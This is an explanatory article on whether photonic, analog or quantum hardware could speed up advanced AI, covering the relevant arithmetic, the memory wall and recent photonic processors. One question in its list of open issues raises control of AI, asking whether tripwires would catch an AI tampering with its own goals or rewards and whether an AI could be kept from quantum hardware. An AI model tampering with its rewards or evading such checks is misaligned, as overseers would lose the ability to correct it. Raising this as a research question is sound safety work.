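# Could quantum computing or photonic hardware shift advanced AI timelines, and what would that mean for existential risk?

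## Why might new kinds of computer matter to advanced AI?

Almost all of today's AI runs on electronic chips that store numbers as bits and do arithmetic by switching transistors. Other kinds of computer could do part of that work. Photonic processors perform part of a calculation with light. Analog electronic chips represent numbers as currents and voltages and do arithmetic through the physical behavior of the circuit. Quantum computers hold information in quantum states and, for certain problems, reach an answer in far fewer steps than any known method on an ordinary computer. If one of these made AI much cheaper or much more capable, advanced AI might arrive sooner than people expect, leaving less time to make it safe. Some researchers therefore ask how such hardware could affect existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future potential.

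### The exchange on the EA Forum

An early version of the question appeared on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members worry about AI. On 23 March 2022 Pablo Moreno, posting as PabloAMC, published *Meditations on careers in AI Safety* there. He was finishing a doctorate in quantum algorithms and had to choose between a research post in AI safety and a well-paid job at a quantum computing startup. Mantas Mazeika, an AI researcher, replied that Moreno could do a lot for AI safety by staying in quantum computing.

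Mazeika expected photonic and analog hardware to have "enormous impacts on capabilities", like the first impact of GPUs between 2012 and 2019. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are chips first designed to draw images that now do most of AI's calculation.) He considered quantum computing another fundamental advance, perhaps a bit further off, and asked what abilities it would give an AI and how those would affect existential risk. "I haven't heard any good answers to these questions," he wrote.

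Moreno disagreed about quantum computing. For a wide range of problems, it offers only a quadratic speedup, from N steps to about the square root of N. He estimated that error correction and other hardware demands would slow it by about ten orders of magnitude, which makes a net gain on generic problems unlikely. He thought the real strength of quantum computers was predicting how quantum systems behave, as in chemistry and materials science, which he called useful "but it is different from AI". Elsewhere in the thread, he was 95% sure that advanced AI would not use quantum computing.

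The two were partly discussing different questions. Mazeika replied that he wanted to know what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could do with a quantum computer, not whether quantum computers would help anyone build advanced AI. Moreno said that such a superintelligence would be very capable of chemistry. He granted that photonics might play a role in future AI hardware, but said the subject was far from his expertise. Nobody else in the thread discussed photonics, although Mazeika thought it was nearer than quantum computing and likely to matter enormously.

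In *A tough career decision*, which he posted on 9 April 2022, Moreno still thought it very unlikely that quantum computing would affect AI safety, and leaned towards a job at Xanadu, a quantum computing startup.

### What the safety community has asked

Moreno had worked on the subject before. In *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence alignment research*, Sevilla and Moreno (2019) asked whether expertise in quantum computing would help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Sevilla (2019), in a forum summary with the same title, explained that the paper grew out of a disagreement between the two over whether current alignment research would still be useful if advanced AI ran partly on quantum computers. They tentatively concluded that it would, since researchers can mostly treat a quantum computer as a black box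 that speeds up certain calculations.

In *Quantum Computing*, a November 2019 report, Jaime Sevilla considered what a philanthropist who cares about the long-term future should fund. The report took about 80 hours, and he offered its results as educated guesses. He thought quantum computing could make significantly more computing power available for AI, probably through quadratic speedups, with some chance of exponential ones for a narrow class of problems. He was "medium excited" about research into how that would affect AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will reach given abilities. Sevilla expected quantum computing neither to help nor to hinder alignment research. He thought the threat to encryption was real but that government bodies and industry were already giving it suitable attention. He guessed, very tentatively, that quantum computers would not significantly raise the risk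 from engineered organisms.

He therefore recommended some more exploratory work, including a project of about 100 hours on when quantum computers will arrive and whether governments can regulate them. But he advised against funding research in quantum computing itself, or choosing a career in it, for philanthropic reasons.

Between them, these people and a few others have left a fairly long list of questions:

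- How would progress in quantum computing change AI timelines, and how would it change the race between developers? Sevilla raised both. A reader of his summary wondered whether knowledge of the field would also help to forecast which kinds of machine learning come to dominate.
- Which AI designs would quantum computing favour, compared with a plain increase in computing power? Are there "dormant" algorithms, well understood in theory but too expensive to run, that it would make practical? How much depends on the speedup being exponential? These are Sevilla's questions too.
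- Could quantum computers help engineers design better chips for AI, or better quantum computers, so that one gain feeds the next?
- Mazeika pointed out that forecasting suffers mostly from missing information: a superintelligence that cannot see half the chessboard can still lose. Would a quantum computer help it there?
- AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, runs on ordinary chips. Has it made the hopes for quantum simulation of molecules irrelevant, Mazeika asked, or would a quantum version beat it? And do exponential speedups apply only to simulating quantum systems, or to complex systems more generally?
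- Would an advanced AI be a quantum agent through and through, or an ordinary program that calls on a quantum computer for some subtasks? Sevilla and Moreno left open whether anyone can predict enough about such systems to make alignment research simpler.
- Could an overseer with a quantum computer check the work of an AI that lacks one, and could developers reliably keep the AI away from quantum hardware in the meantime? Would a tripwire, a mechanism that raises an alarm when an AI tampers with its own goals or rewards, still work on a machine whose internal state nobody can read without disturbing it?
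- Will a few large companies control quantum computers, and how easily could governments regulate them? On photonics the policy question is a little different. Watson, in *Beyond Compute*, argues that rules focused primarily on computational power miss some emerging risks, and counts photonic systems among the developments they fail to capture.

Few people have worked on any of this. In *Can Quantum Computation be used to mitigate existential risk?*, LaFemina (2023) counted 10 EA Forum posts tagged quantum computing and 2,431 tagged AI safety, and took the gap as a sign of neglect. It may be, but the count fits just as well with people having looked briefly and then spent their effort elsewhere, as Sevilla advised.

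### What an AI system calculates

Whether cheaper hardware would matter depends on which calculations AI systems do. A neural network performs a long series of simple arithmetic operations, and the results depend on adjustable numbers called weights, of which there can be hundreds of billions. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them. During inference, or ordinary use, the computer runs the network to produce outputs without changing the weights.

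In a typical layer of the network, every output is a weighted sum of the inputs:

y_i = W_i1·x_1 + W_i2·x_2 + … + W_in·x_n

Here the x's are the inputs and the W's are the weights. Computing all the outputs together means multiplying a matrix (the table of weights) by a vector (the list of inputs). The basic step is a multiply-accumulate (MAC), which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights and needs one MAC for each. Researchers usually count the total in floating-point operations (FLOP), and one MAC counts as two. "Compute" means the amount of such calculation used to train or run a system.

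Transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models, consist largely of matrix multiplications. According to Patel and Singh (2026) in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, about two-thirds of a model's weights and operations are in its feed-forward layers, which are plain matrix multiplications. Most of the rest are in attention, which relates each piece of text to the others and is also mostly matrix multiplication. The other steps, such as rescaling the numbers between layers, take few operations, so a device that can only multiply matrices could still be valuable.

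It also gives a way to estimate the compute used to train a model. Processing one token (a word or piece of a word) takes about two FLOP per weight. Training takes about six, because working out how to adjust the weights takes roughly twice as much compute as running the network forwards. Total training compute is therefore about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Meta's LLaMA-3 70B has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about 20 times the figure for OpenAI's GPT-3, 3.1 × 10²³, and public estimates for GPT-4 are around 10²⁵. These models are old, but developers publish little about the size of their newest ones.

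More compute has helped because it allows larger networks and more training data, and a network's errors at predicting text have tended to fall smoothly as both grow. The returns diminish, since each further step of improvement requires multiplying the compute rather than adding a fixed amount. Hodgkins, Petrie and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe advances in AI as "driven in large part by scaling up computing resources", a common view that leaves room for better algorithms and data. Compute also matters for inference, which is the running of a trained model. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, so cheaper inference lets a developer get better answers from a model without training it further.

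### The memory wall

AI chips need time and energy to move data as well as to do arithmetic. Before a chip can multiply by a weight, it has to fetch the weight from memory, and fetching has improved more slowly than multiplying. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while the rate at which they can read memory rose only 17-fold. Engineers call the resulting limit the memory wall. Fetching also uses more energy than arithmetic. Patel and Singh give 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching 64 bits from a separate memory chip, compared with a few picojoules for one arithmetic operation. Those figures come from an old generation of chips, so they are best read as a ratio, with each fetch using hundreds of times more energy than an arithmetic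 operation.

How much this matters depends on how often the chip reuses each number it fetches. In training, and when a model first reads a prompt, the chip handles many tokens at once, so it uses each fetched number in many multiplications, and arithmetic speed is often the limit. When a language model writes its answer, it produces one token at a time, and the chip must read the weights again for each token. The weights of LLaMA-3 70B take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A chip that could hold them all and read 4,000 gigabytes a second would need 0.035 seconds to read them once, which limits output to about 29 tokens a second for a single user, however fast its arithmetic.

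Operators reduce the problem by serving many users together, so that each fetch of the weights serves all of them. But each user's conversation also has its own store of intermediate results, the key-value cache, which grows with the length of the text and which the chip must reread for every new token. Ma and Patterson, who both work at Google, conclude that research on inference hardware should concentrate on memory and on the delays in links between chips. They leave out faster arithmetic because they consider it relatively easy to deliver. Their argument weakens the case that more efficient multiplication would transform AI, though it concerns inference and applies much less to training.

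Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued for in 1967 in a debate about parallel machines, puts a number on the difficulty. Suppose a new device handles a share p of the total cost and makes that share s times cheaper. Then

overall gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If matrix arithmetic makes up half the cost of running a model (p = 0.5) and a new chip makes it 100 times cheaper (s = 100), running the model becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 1.98, times cheaper. Even if the arithmetic were free, the gain would be only twofold. A tenfold gain requires the new device to take over work that accounts for at least nine-tenths of the cost. Knowing that a chip multiplies matrices 100 times more efficiently is therefore of little use without knowing p.

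But p can change, because designers shape models around the hardware they have. Patel and Singh interpret the recent history of attention as a series of changes that shrank the key-value cache to reduce memory traffic. If arithmetic took almost no time, designers would have a reason to build models that do more calculation for each number they fetch from memory. Diffusion models, which draft a whole output at once and then refine it repeatedly, are one existing candidate. Of the current trends in Ma and Patterson's survey, diffusion is the only one that raises demand for compute but not for memory. So Amdahl's law gives a fair estimate of the speedup for today's models on a new chip, but its estimate is probably too low for models designed for that chip.

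### Cheaper steps or fewer steps

Photonic and analog chips aim to do the same arithmetic as a GPU using less time and energy. Quanta Magazine's *AI Needs Enormous Computing Power. Could Light-Based Chips Help?* traces much of the present interest in photonic chips to a 2017 paper that showed how to put optical matrix multiplication into practice. The layer with 16.8 million weights still needs 16.8 million MACs on such a device, so any savings come from making each MAC faster or less energy-intensive. In principle, nearly every neural network would benefit, and Amdahl's law describes how much the gain would reduce the total time and energy.

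A quantum computer can reduce the other factor, the number of steps. A search through a trillion possibilities takes up to a trillion checks on an ordinary computer and roughly a million on a quantum one. But each quantum step is far slower and more expensive, so the reduction has to be very large to be worthwhile, and it is only possible for problems with a known, suitable quantum algorithm. Multiplying a network's weights by its inputs is not obviously one of those problems. Quantum algorithms also don't usually offer a new way of thinking about AI. As Sevilla noted, most research in the area aims to speed up known algorithms.

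Photonic and quantum computing are easy to confuse because some companies, such as PsiQuantum, build quantum computers that use light. The prospects of these machines depend on error correction and quantum algorithms. A photonic processor for neural networks needs neither, but it has to beat a GPU at multiplying matrices, even after counting the time and energy spent converting the numbers into light and back.

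## Can light do AI's arithmetic more cheaply than transistors?

In a photonic processor, light passes through components that dim, delay and combine it, and the light that comes out encodes the results of many multiplications and additions. Passing light through the components takes very little energy, so the energy used per operation depends mainly on how many operations the processor performs for each conversion between digital numbers and light.

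In the channels of a silicon chip, light travels at 0.3 to 0.5 times its speed in empty space, about as fast as a signal in a well-designed electrical line, according to *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026). The paper calls it a misconception that the speed of light is what makes photonics attractive. Light does have an advantage over a chip's dense wiring, where resistance and capacitance slow signals and doubling the length of a wire can more than double the delay. Light avoids this and crosses a centimeter of chip in under 100 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Beams of different colors can also share one channel with almost no interference, so the same components can do several calculations at once.

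### From one product to a whole matrix

Suppose a network has to multiply an input of 0.5 by a weight of 0.6. In an interferometer mesh, a modulator first sets the amplitude of a light wave (the height of its oscillation) to 0.5. The wave then enters a Mach–Zehnder interferometer, which splits it between two paths, delays it on one of them and recombines the halves. The halves reinforce each other where their crests coincide and cancel where a crest meets a trough, so the delay determines how the light divides between two exits. If the delay is θ, with 360 degrees for a whole wave, one exit receives cos(θ/2) of the original amplitude and the other receives sin(θ/2). A delay of about 106 degrees makes these fractions 0.6 and 0.8, so the light leaves the first exit with an amplitude of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, the product, and the second with 0.4.

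An interferometer also has a second entrance, which lets it add. If a wave of amplitude 0.1 enters there at the same moment, the exits carry

y_1 = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.38

y_2 = −0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = −0.34

where a minus sign means a wave with its crests and troughs swapped. The light has multiplied a vector of two numbers by a 2 × 2 matrix, and the operator had to set only one delay.

One delay can't produce every set of four weights, because a single interferometer only rotates the input vector. To get an arbitrary matrix, engineers use the singular value decomposition (SVD), which expresses any matrix as a rotation, a stretch and another rotation. A mesh of interferometers performs each rotation, and a row of components that dim or amplify the light performs the stretch between them. An N × N matrix needs about N² adjustable parts. Detectors then turn the light into electric currents,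 and analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) digitize the currents. The 2017 experiment that revived interest in the field worked this way. *Silicon Photonic Phase Shifters and Their Applications* describes how Shen and colleagues built it from 56 interferometers and set each one with a tiny heater.

Weight banks are simpler to program. Each input gets its own color of light, and the input's value sets the brightness. A microring, a small loop that responds to one color, lets through a fraction of that color equal to the weight, so a beam at 0.5 brightness that meets a ring set to 0.6 comes out at 0.3. A detector then adds up the brightness of all the colors. But neural networks need negative numbers and brightness can't be negative, so the chip has to split each factor into a positive and a negative part and calculate up to four products instead of one. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this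 raises hardware complexity and energy use two to four times.

A time-multiplexed crossbar encodes the weights in light rather than in the settings of the hardware. Fast modulators write each weight and the input it multiplies onto separate beams. The beams meet where a row crosses a column, and a detector there produces a current proportional to the product of the two numbers. The next pair then arrives, and the detector adds their product to the running total. An 8 × 8 crossbar builds up 64 totals at once.

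### What one multiplication costs

A simple energy budget shows when any of this pays. Let E_in be the energy needed to turn one digital number into light, E_out the energy needed to detect one result and convert it back, and E_weight the energy needed to set one weight. Multiplying a vector by an N × N matrix takes N² MACs but involves only N inputs and N outputs. The conversions therefore cost N × (E_in + E_out) in total, or (E_in + E_out)/N for each MAC. Setting the weights costs N² × E_weight. If the processor then uses the same matrix on B vectors, it performs B × N² MACs, and each one's share of the setting cost is E_weight/B. With the laser and memory energy per MAC added,

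energy per MAC = (E_in + E_out)/N + E_weight/B + E_laser + E_memory

Suppose, as a round number, that E_in, E_out and E_weight are 1 picojoule each. Leaving out the laser and the memory, the cost in picojoules per MAC is:

| Matrix size | Weights used once (B = 1) | Weights used 1,000 times (B = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| N = 8 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| N = 256 | 1.01 | 0.009 |

The larger matrix uses 28 times less energy per operation if the processor reuses the weights a thousand times, but only about a fifth less if it uses them once. A photonic processor therefore needs both a large matrix and plenty of weight reuse to be efficient.

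For comparison, Nvidia rates its H200, a data-center GPU, at 3,958 trillion operations a second (TOPS) at 700 watts. Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026), in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, calculate this as 5.65 TOPS per watt. At two operations per MAC, the GPU uses about 0.35 picojoules per MAC. With the assumed conversion energies, computing with light would take a fortieth of that energy in the table's best case and at least three times as much in the left-hand column.

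The relevant column depends on the job. A 256 × 256 core holds 65,536 weights at a time, and LLaMA-3 70B has enough weights to fill it more than a million times. Unless an operator buys a million cores, each one has to keep loading new weights, and B is the number of tokens it processes between loads. When the model reads a prompt of 1,000 tokens, B can be 1,000. When it writes an answer for a single user, B is 1, and each new weight also has to be fetched from memory, which using light doesn't make more efficient.

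Light loss also limits how large designers can make N. In *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators*, Jahannia, Amirany and Dalir (2026) calculate that a 16 × 16 mesh loses about 6.5 decibels in its components and another 12 from splitting each input among 16 destinations. This leaves about one seventieth of the light, which is at or near the limit of what a practical laser and detector can handle. They therefore build their design from 4 × 4 units. Other layouts send each beam through fewer components and have reached larger sizes, but *All-optical temporal integration mediated by subwavelength heat antennas* (2025) still describes matrices beyond 64 × 64 as challenging.

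The laser also has to stay on while the chip waits for data, whereas idle circuits in an electronic chip can save power. Jahannia and colleagues point out that a photonic accelerator that is busy half the time uses about twice as much laser energy per result as one that is always busy.

### The price of precision

The 1 picojoule in the example stands for a particular precision. A converter that handles b bits has to tell 2^b levels apart, which means 16 levels for 4 bits and 256 for 8. In the simplest kind of fast ADC, a separate circuit checks each boundary between neighboring levels, so one more bit doubles the number of circuits. Other designs need fewer circuits, but their energy also tends to rise with the number of levels. Zhu and colleagues use a standard rule for both directions of conversion:

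converter power = constant × 2^b × f

where f is the number of conversions per second. Going from 4 bits to 8 therefore multiplies the energy of each conversion by 16. Their formula for laser power contains the same factor. Each extra bit halves the gap between levels while the detector's noise stays the same, so the light has to be brighter to keep the levels apart.

Large matrices save energy but make this problem worse. The exact sum of 128 products of 8-bit numbers needs about 23 bits, and an 8-bit ADC discards most of them. In *A New Kind of Computer*, Nick Harris, founder of the photonics company Lightmatter, explains two ways its processor limits this loss. The processor scales each block of numbers so that the largest one fills the available range, then undoes the scaling digitally. It also amplifies the analog result before the ADC reads it, which makes small differences large enough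 to register but may push the largest values out of range.

AI has been moving towards low precision, which helps photonics. Harris notes that neural networks have gone from 32-bit numbers to as few as 4 bits for some operations. Digital chips also benefit, but less. The circuitry of a digital multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so going from 8 bits to 4 makes it about four times smaller, while a converter's energy use falls 16-fold. Photonics' prospects will improve considerably if developers settle on 4-bit arithmetic for most purposes, but the converters will cancel much of the gain if the hard parts need 8 bits or more.

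### Why attention is hard for light

In a feed-forward layer, the weights stay fixed after training, so an operator can calculate a photonic chip's settings in advance. In attention, the model calculates a query and a key, each a list of numbers, for every token. It then multiplies the matrix of queries by the matrix of keys to determine which tokens are relevant to each other. Both matrices depend on the text the user has just sent, so the operator can't calculate the chip's settings for this multiplication in advance.

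An interferometer mesh is very slow to switch to a new matrix. Zhu and colleagues report that an ordinary processor takes about 1.5 milliseconds to calculate the settings for a 12 × 12 matrix. A photonic core running at 5 gigahertz could perform 7.5 million steps in that time. The adjustable parts then need another 10 nanoseconds to 10 microseconds to reach their new settings.

Some reuse remains. While a model reads a 1,000-token prompt, each key can be compared with up to 1,000 queries. But when the model writes its answer, each new token adds only one or a few queries to compare with all the stored keys, so B drops to a handful at best.

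Crossbars avoid the problem because they have no settings to change, so the term E_weight/B disappears. At each step, an N × N crossbar converts N numbers from each matrix and performs N² MACs, so converting the inputs takes 2 × E_in/N per MAC. It reads its totals only after n steps, where n is the length of the sums, which adds E_out/n per MAC. However, a crossbar can't save energy by keeping weights fixed, because it converts every number afresh even in a feed-forward layer.

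Ning, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *General-Purpose Photonic Computing Primitive for Contemporary Artificial Intelligence*, get the same freedom in a different way. Their chip uses the identity (a + b)² − (a − b)² = 4ab. One branch of the circuit shifts the light by an amount that depends on the square of the sum, another does the same with the difference, and subtracting the two readings gives the product, including its sign. They project that a scaled-up chip would reach 9.52 TOPS per watt with fixed weights and 4.60 when both matrices change, so being unable to reuse weights would roughly halve the efficiency. The prototype sets its phases with heaters and accepts 12,500 sets of inputs a second, while the fast modulators on other chips accept billions.

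### Whole systems in simulation

Laboratories often report the efficiency of the optical core alone, without the converters and memory it depends on. Zhu and colleagues tried to correct for this by simulating complete systems of all three types under the same conditions: eight cores of 8 × 8, twelve colors of light, 8-bit precision and a clock rate of 5 gigahertz. Each system performed two tasks of about 2.1 million MACs each. The first passed four vectors through a fixed layer with 512 inputs and 1,024 outputs. The second, which represented attention, multiplied four queries by a matrix of keys of the same size.

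The time-multiplexed crossbar did best. It was more energy-efficient than Nvidia's B200, a newer GPU than the H200, and competitive with the older A100 when the comparison also included chip area. The interferometer mesh and the weight bank lost much of their advantage to conversion, data movement and control, and the mesh could not do the attention task. In further runs with different settings, converters and modulators consistently used more energy than the laser or the memory.

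The crossbar result is encouraging, but it comes from a simulation, and the same researchers developed both the simulator and the winning design. The test also put the other two designs at a disadvantage, because it used only four vectors per matrix (B = 4), which gave them little chance to reuse their weights once set. A long prompt would have suited them better.

Later designs build on the same crossbar. In *MDTransformer*, Serunjogi, Putra and colleagues (2026) simulate a version that uses 40.6% less energy than another photonic design by sending light through each channel in several distinct patterns instead of several colors. That saving is at an effective precision of 4 bits or less, and it is little evidence of how the design would compare with GPUs.

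### The processors that people have built

The best-known hardware results appeared in *Nature* in April 2025, in two papers from competing companies.

Lightmatter's processor combines six chips in one package, with four 128 × 128 cores, about a million photonic components and 50 billion transistors. It uses light for the inputs and keeps the weights in electronic circuits at the detectors to avoid slow optical settings. It performed 65.5 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit format with shared scaling, using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power.

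It also ran real neural networks: ResNet, which classifies images; BERT, an early transformer for language; and programs that play Atari games. Lightmatter says this was the first time a photonic processor had run unmodified networks. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one version of ResNet, without retraining, reached 97.8% of the accuracy it has with 32-bit digital arithmetic. Precision had been the field's great weakness, and this result is strong evidence that a photonic processor can be accurate enough for useful networks.

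Lightmatter's power figures work out at 0.82 TOPS per watt, about a seventh of the H200's rating, so they are not evidence that light does arithmetic with less energy. The comparison is unfair to Lightmatter because the GPU's rating is for 8-bit numbers and assumes the chip can skip half the weights as zeros. Each of those conditions roughly doubles the rated speed on Nvidia chips of this generation. Without them the GPU would still lead, by a little under two to one. Lightmatter's control circuits also use an older manufacturing process, and a newer one would narrow the gap. But Dumé (2025), in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*, goes too far in reporting that the new chips match electronic ones in raw performance. Harris presents the processor as a look ahead and says the problem to solve today is connecting chips, which Lightmatter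 is now fully committed to.

Lightelligence, a company that Yichen Shen founded in 2017, has an accelerator called PACE that suits a different job, solving Ising problems. These involve finding the best arrangement of many two-way choices that affect one another. PACE has a 64 × 64 matrix and more than 16,000 photonic components, and its inputs are binary, with each beam either bright or dark. To search for a solution, it multiplies the inputs by the matrix, then electronics compare every result with a threshold and feed a new set of ones and zeros back in, repeating until the pattern settles. Random noise can help this search escape poor solutions, but it doesn't help a language model in this way.

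PACE is fast, at about 3 nanoseconds per cycle, but accounts of its advantage differ. Dumé reports that it solves an Ising problem 500 times faster than the best GPU-based systems. The journal's press summary, Nature Asia's *コンピューティング:光速で処理するチップ* (2025), also gives a factor of 500, but as a reduction in delay compared with small photonic circuits and single components. Liu and colleagues, who work at Lightelligence, put the gain over commercial GPUs at two orders of magnitude. These figures all concern delay on a special kind of problem, so they don't show how much energy is needed to run a language model. Lightelligence now has a newer chip intended for language models. According to *光计算来到商业化拐点，中国企业开始创造自己的“硬件彩票”* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, the first everyday use of the company's technology was recognizing images for the door-entry system at its own offices,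 several hundred times a day.

Meyer and colleagues built a much smaller machine and reported its errors in unusual detail. Their chip has nine inputs and three outputs, and does both the multiplying and the adding in light. A single pass has an average error of 19.4%. Averaging four measurements reduces this to 10.9%, but more repeats can't reduce it below about 3%, mostly because the weights are slightly off. The team trained two networks on ordinary computers, adding artificial noise to make them more tolerant of errors, and ran 97.5% and 99% of the work optically. One network recognized handwritten digits with 98.1% accuracy. The other got 72% on a sample of 400 small color photographs, a task on which good digital networks exceed 90%. Moving its last layer to a digital processor raised its accuracy by 6 percentage points.

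The projected power draw is 2.5 watts for 27 billion MACs a second, or about 93 picojoules per MAC. Converters and amplifiers use most of that power. This is the (E_in + E_out)/N term when N is very small and the energy use of real components replaces the 1 picojoule assumed for convenience.

| Machine | Matrix size | TOPS per watt | Picojoules per MAC | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues | 9 × 3 | 0.022 | 93 | Projected power for a working chip |
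| Lightmatter | four of 128 × 128 | 0.82 | 2.4 | Reported speed and power |
| Ning and colleagues | scaled-up design | 4.60 to 9.52 | 0.21 to 0.43 | Projection |
| Nvidia H200 | not applicable | 5.65 | 0.35 | Maker's peak rating, 8-bit |

### Lumai and the claim of 90% less energy

Lumai, a spin-out from the University of Oxford, has come closest to running current language models with light. Its computer sends beams through open space instead of channels on a chip, using lenses to spread and gather them. This gives it room for a matrix of up to 2,048 × 2,048. At that size, the conversion overhead per MAC is almost zero. *A first for optical compute* (Lumai, 28 April 2026) announces that the company's Iris Nova server runs Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights in real time. These models are well behind the current best, but they are far larger than BERT, and running them is a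 considerable advance.

How much of the work the light does is less clear. Lumai describes a system in which an optical engine does the heavy matrix calculations and a digital processor handles control and software. In *The Matrix Math That's Breaking Your Inference Stack* (2026), Phil Burr of Lumai writes that matrix multiplication makes up well over 90% of the arithmetic in a language model's inference. That sets a rough ceiling on the optical share, but Burr gives no figure for what Iris Nova achieves and does not say whether its optics handle the matrix products inside attention. The optical share of the arithmetic also can't be treated as a share of the energy, because much of the energy is used to move data.

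Burr gives the precision as INT4/INT8, meaning whole numbers of 4 or 8 bits. Lumai's *Designed for the Inference Era* gives it as "INT4/INT8-equivalent", a more natural description of an analog machine, whose results carry some noise. Neither reports how accurate the Llama models are on the optical hardware compared with a GPU, which would be more useful to know.

At the launch, Lumai claimed "up to 90% lower energy consumption than conventional architectures". Burr made a narrower claim, that the server uses roughly ten times less energy per inference than "GPU-based equivalents" on prefill, the work it targets. Prefill is the reading of the prompt, where light should do best. Burr doesn't name the GPU, the precision it ran at or the number of users it served, and any of these could change the ratio several-fold. Lumai's *Why Disaggregated Inference Needs Two Different Solutions* describes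 the saving as something the server "will deliver", not something it has already delivered. DataCentreNews UK noted that the launch announcement included no independent benchmarks.

Even if the figure is right, a tenfold saving on prefill would reduce an AI service's total energy use by a smaller factor, because writing answers would take as much energy as before. By Amdahl's law, a service that spends half its energy reading prompts and half writing answers would use 45% less in total. A service that reads long documents and writes short summaries would save more, and one whose models reason at length before answering would save less.

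A more recent claim is harder to reconcile with this. In a November 2026 announcement, Photonics Online's *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology*, Lumai claims at least 16 times better energy efficiency for inference overall when its servers handle prefill and silicon chips generate the answers. If light made prefill ten times more efficient and nothing else changed, inference overall could improve at most tenfold. Either the two figures must refer to different systems or baselines, or the silicon chips must account for part of the gain.

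Better evidence may come from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, which plans to install Iris servers in a laboratory in a commercial data center and test them openly on real workloads. David Lewis, its chief science and technology officer, called Lumai's technology the most mature optical platform that ARIA had evaluated, and said the tests would examine its potential to save energy. ARIA (2026) has put £50 million into the laboratory and compares new hardware with a commercial baseline that keeps changing, which is the right comparison for a claim about catching up with GPUs.

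### Training with light

All these machines ran neural networks already trained on electronic chips. Lumai, for example, ran Llama models, which Meta trained on GPUs. To lower the cost of making frontier models, and not just of running them, photonic hardware has to handle training too.

Researchers have trained small networks on photonic chips. MIT EECS's *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency* reports that a chip by Bandyopadhyay and colleagues did this in 2024. *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate*, from the same year, describes a core with just two modulators that learned to classify images of 112 × 112 pixels and could change its weights up to 60 billion times a second. That core performs 120 billion operations a second, so it would take more than a million years to perform the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train LLaMA-3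 70B. A large developer could use many faster cores, so the gap in speed matters less than two other difficulties.

One problem is precision. If a weight can take 256 values between 0 and 1, the smallest possible change is about 0.004, so a training adjustment of 0.0001 is lost to rounding. Developers who train with low-precision arithmetic avoid this by keeping a more exact copy of the weights in digital memory, and a photonic system could do the same. But analog errors would also affect the calculated adjustments, and systematic errors, unlike random noise, do not average out over many examples.

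Training is also difficult because it needs more kinds of multiplication. To work out how to adjust the weights, the computer runs errors backwards through each layer and multiplies them by the layer's earlier inputs. The errors and inputs both change with every batch of examples, much as the matrices in attention do. Some designs store weights in phase-change materials, which hold their setting without power but wear out. Jahannia and colleagues give their endurance as a million to a hundred million changes. At one change every microsecond, even the most durable would last only 100 seconds.

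## Does light matter more for moving data between chips?

Optical interconnects use light only to carry data, while the chips at either end calculate electronically. This technology is much more mature than photonic processors. Large AI data centers already send data between racks as light, and the newest equipment brings the light to within millimeters of the chips.

### Why training depends on links

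A large model doesn't fit on one chip. The weights of LLaMA-3 70B need 140 gigabytes, and training it takes several times that much memory because the GPUs must also store the adjustments to the weights and a more exact copy of them. Developers therefore split a training run among thousands of GPUs. Some GPUs hold different parts of the model and pass intermediate results to one another. Others hold copies of the same part, work on different examples and then pool their adjustments so that the copies stay identical. A GPU may be idle while it waits for data from another. Gilad Shainer, who runs Nvidia's networking business, said that a whole data center now works as one computer, as a single server used to (Chen, 2026, *Nvidia exec on progress of CPO production and pluggable optics*).

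Two networks carry most of this traffic. The scale-up network joins the GPUs in a rack closely enough for them to share memory, and the scale-out network joins the racks. Each of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs can send 900 gigabytes a second over the scale-up network and 100 gigabytes a second over the scale-out network, according to *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. At those speeds, sending one full set of adjustments for LLaMA-3 70B, at 16 bits each, would take about 0.16 seconds within a rack and 1.4 seconds between racks. In practice, each GPU sends only part of the set and calculates while it sends, which hides much of the delay. Developers still try to keep the heaviest traffic inside a rack.

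Fast links also ease the memory wall. If 72 chips that each read 4,000 gigabytes a second hold equal shares of LLaMA-3 70B, they can read all its weights in about 0.0005 seconds, compared with 0.035 seconds for one chip. But they have to exchange results at every layer, so the gain depends on how quickly the links respond. Nvidia's GB200 system uses only copper to closely link 72 GPUs, up from 8, and Patel and colleagues credit the increase with a very large gain in throughput.

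### What light adds

Electrical signals fade quickly in copper at high data rates. At 200 gigabits a second per lane, a copper link reaches two meters at most, which limits a scale-up network to one or two racks. Nvidia has responded by packing more GPUs into each rack. Its planned Kyber rack holds 144 GPU packages at four times the present density, which makes it harder to power and cool. Light travels much further through fiber before fading, so engineers could spread the same network over many racks.

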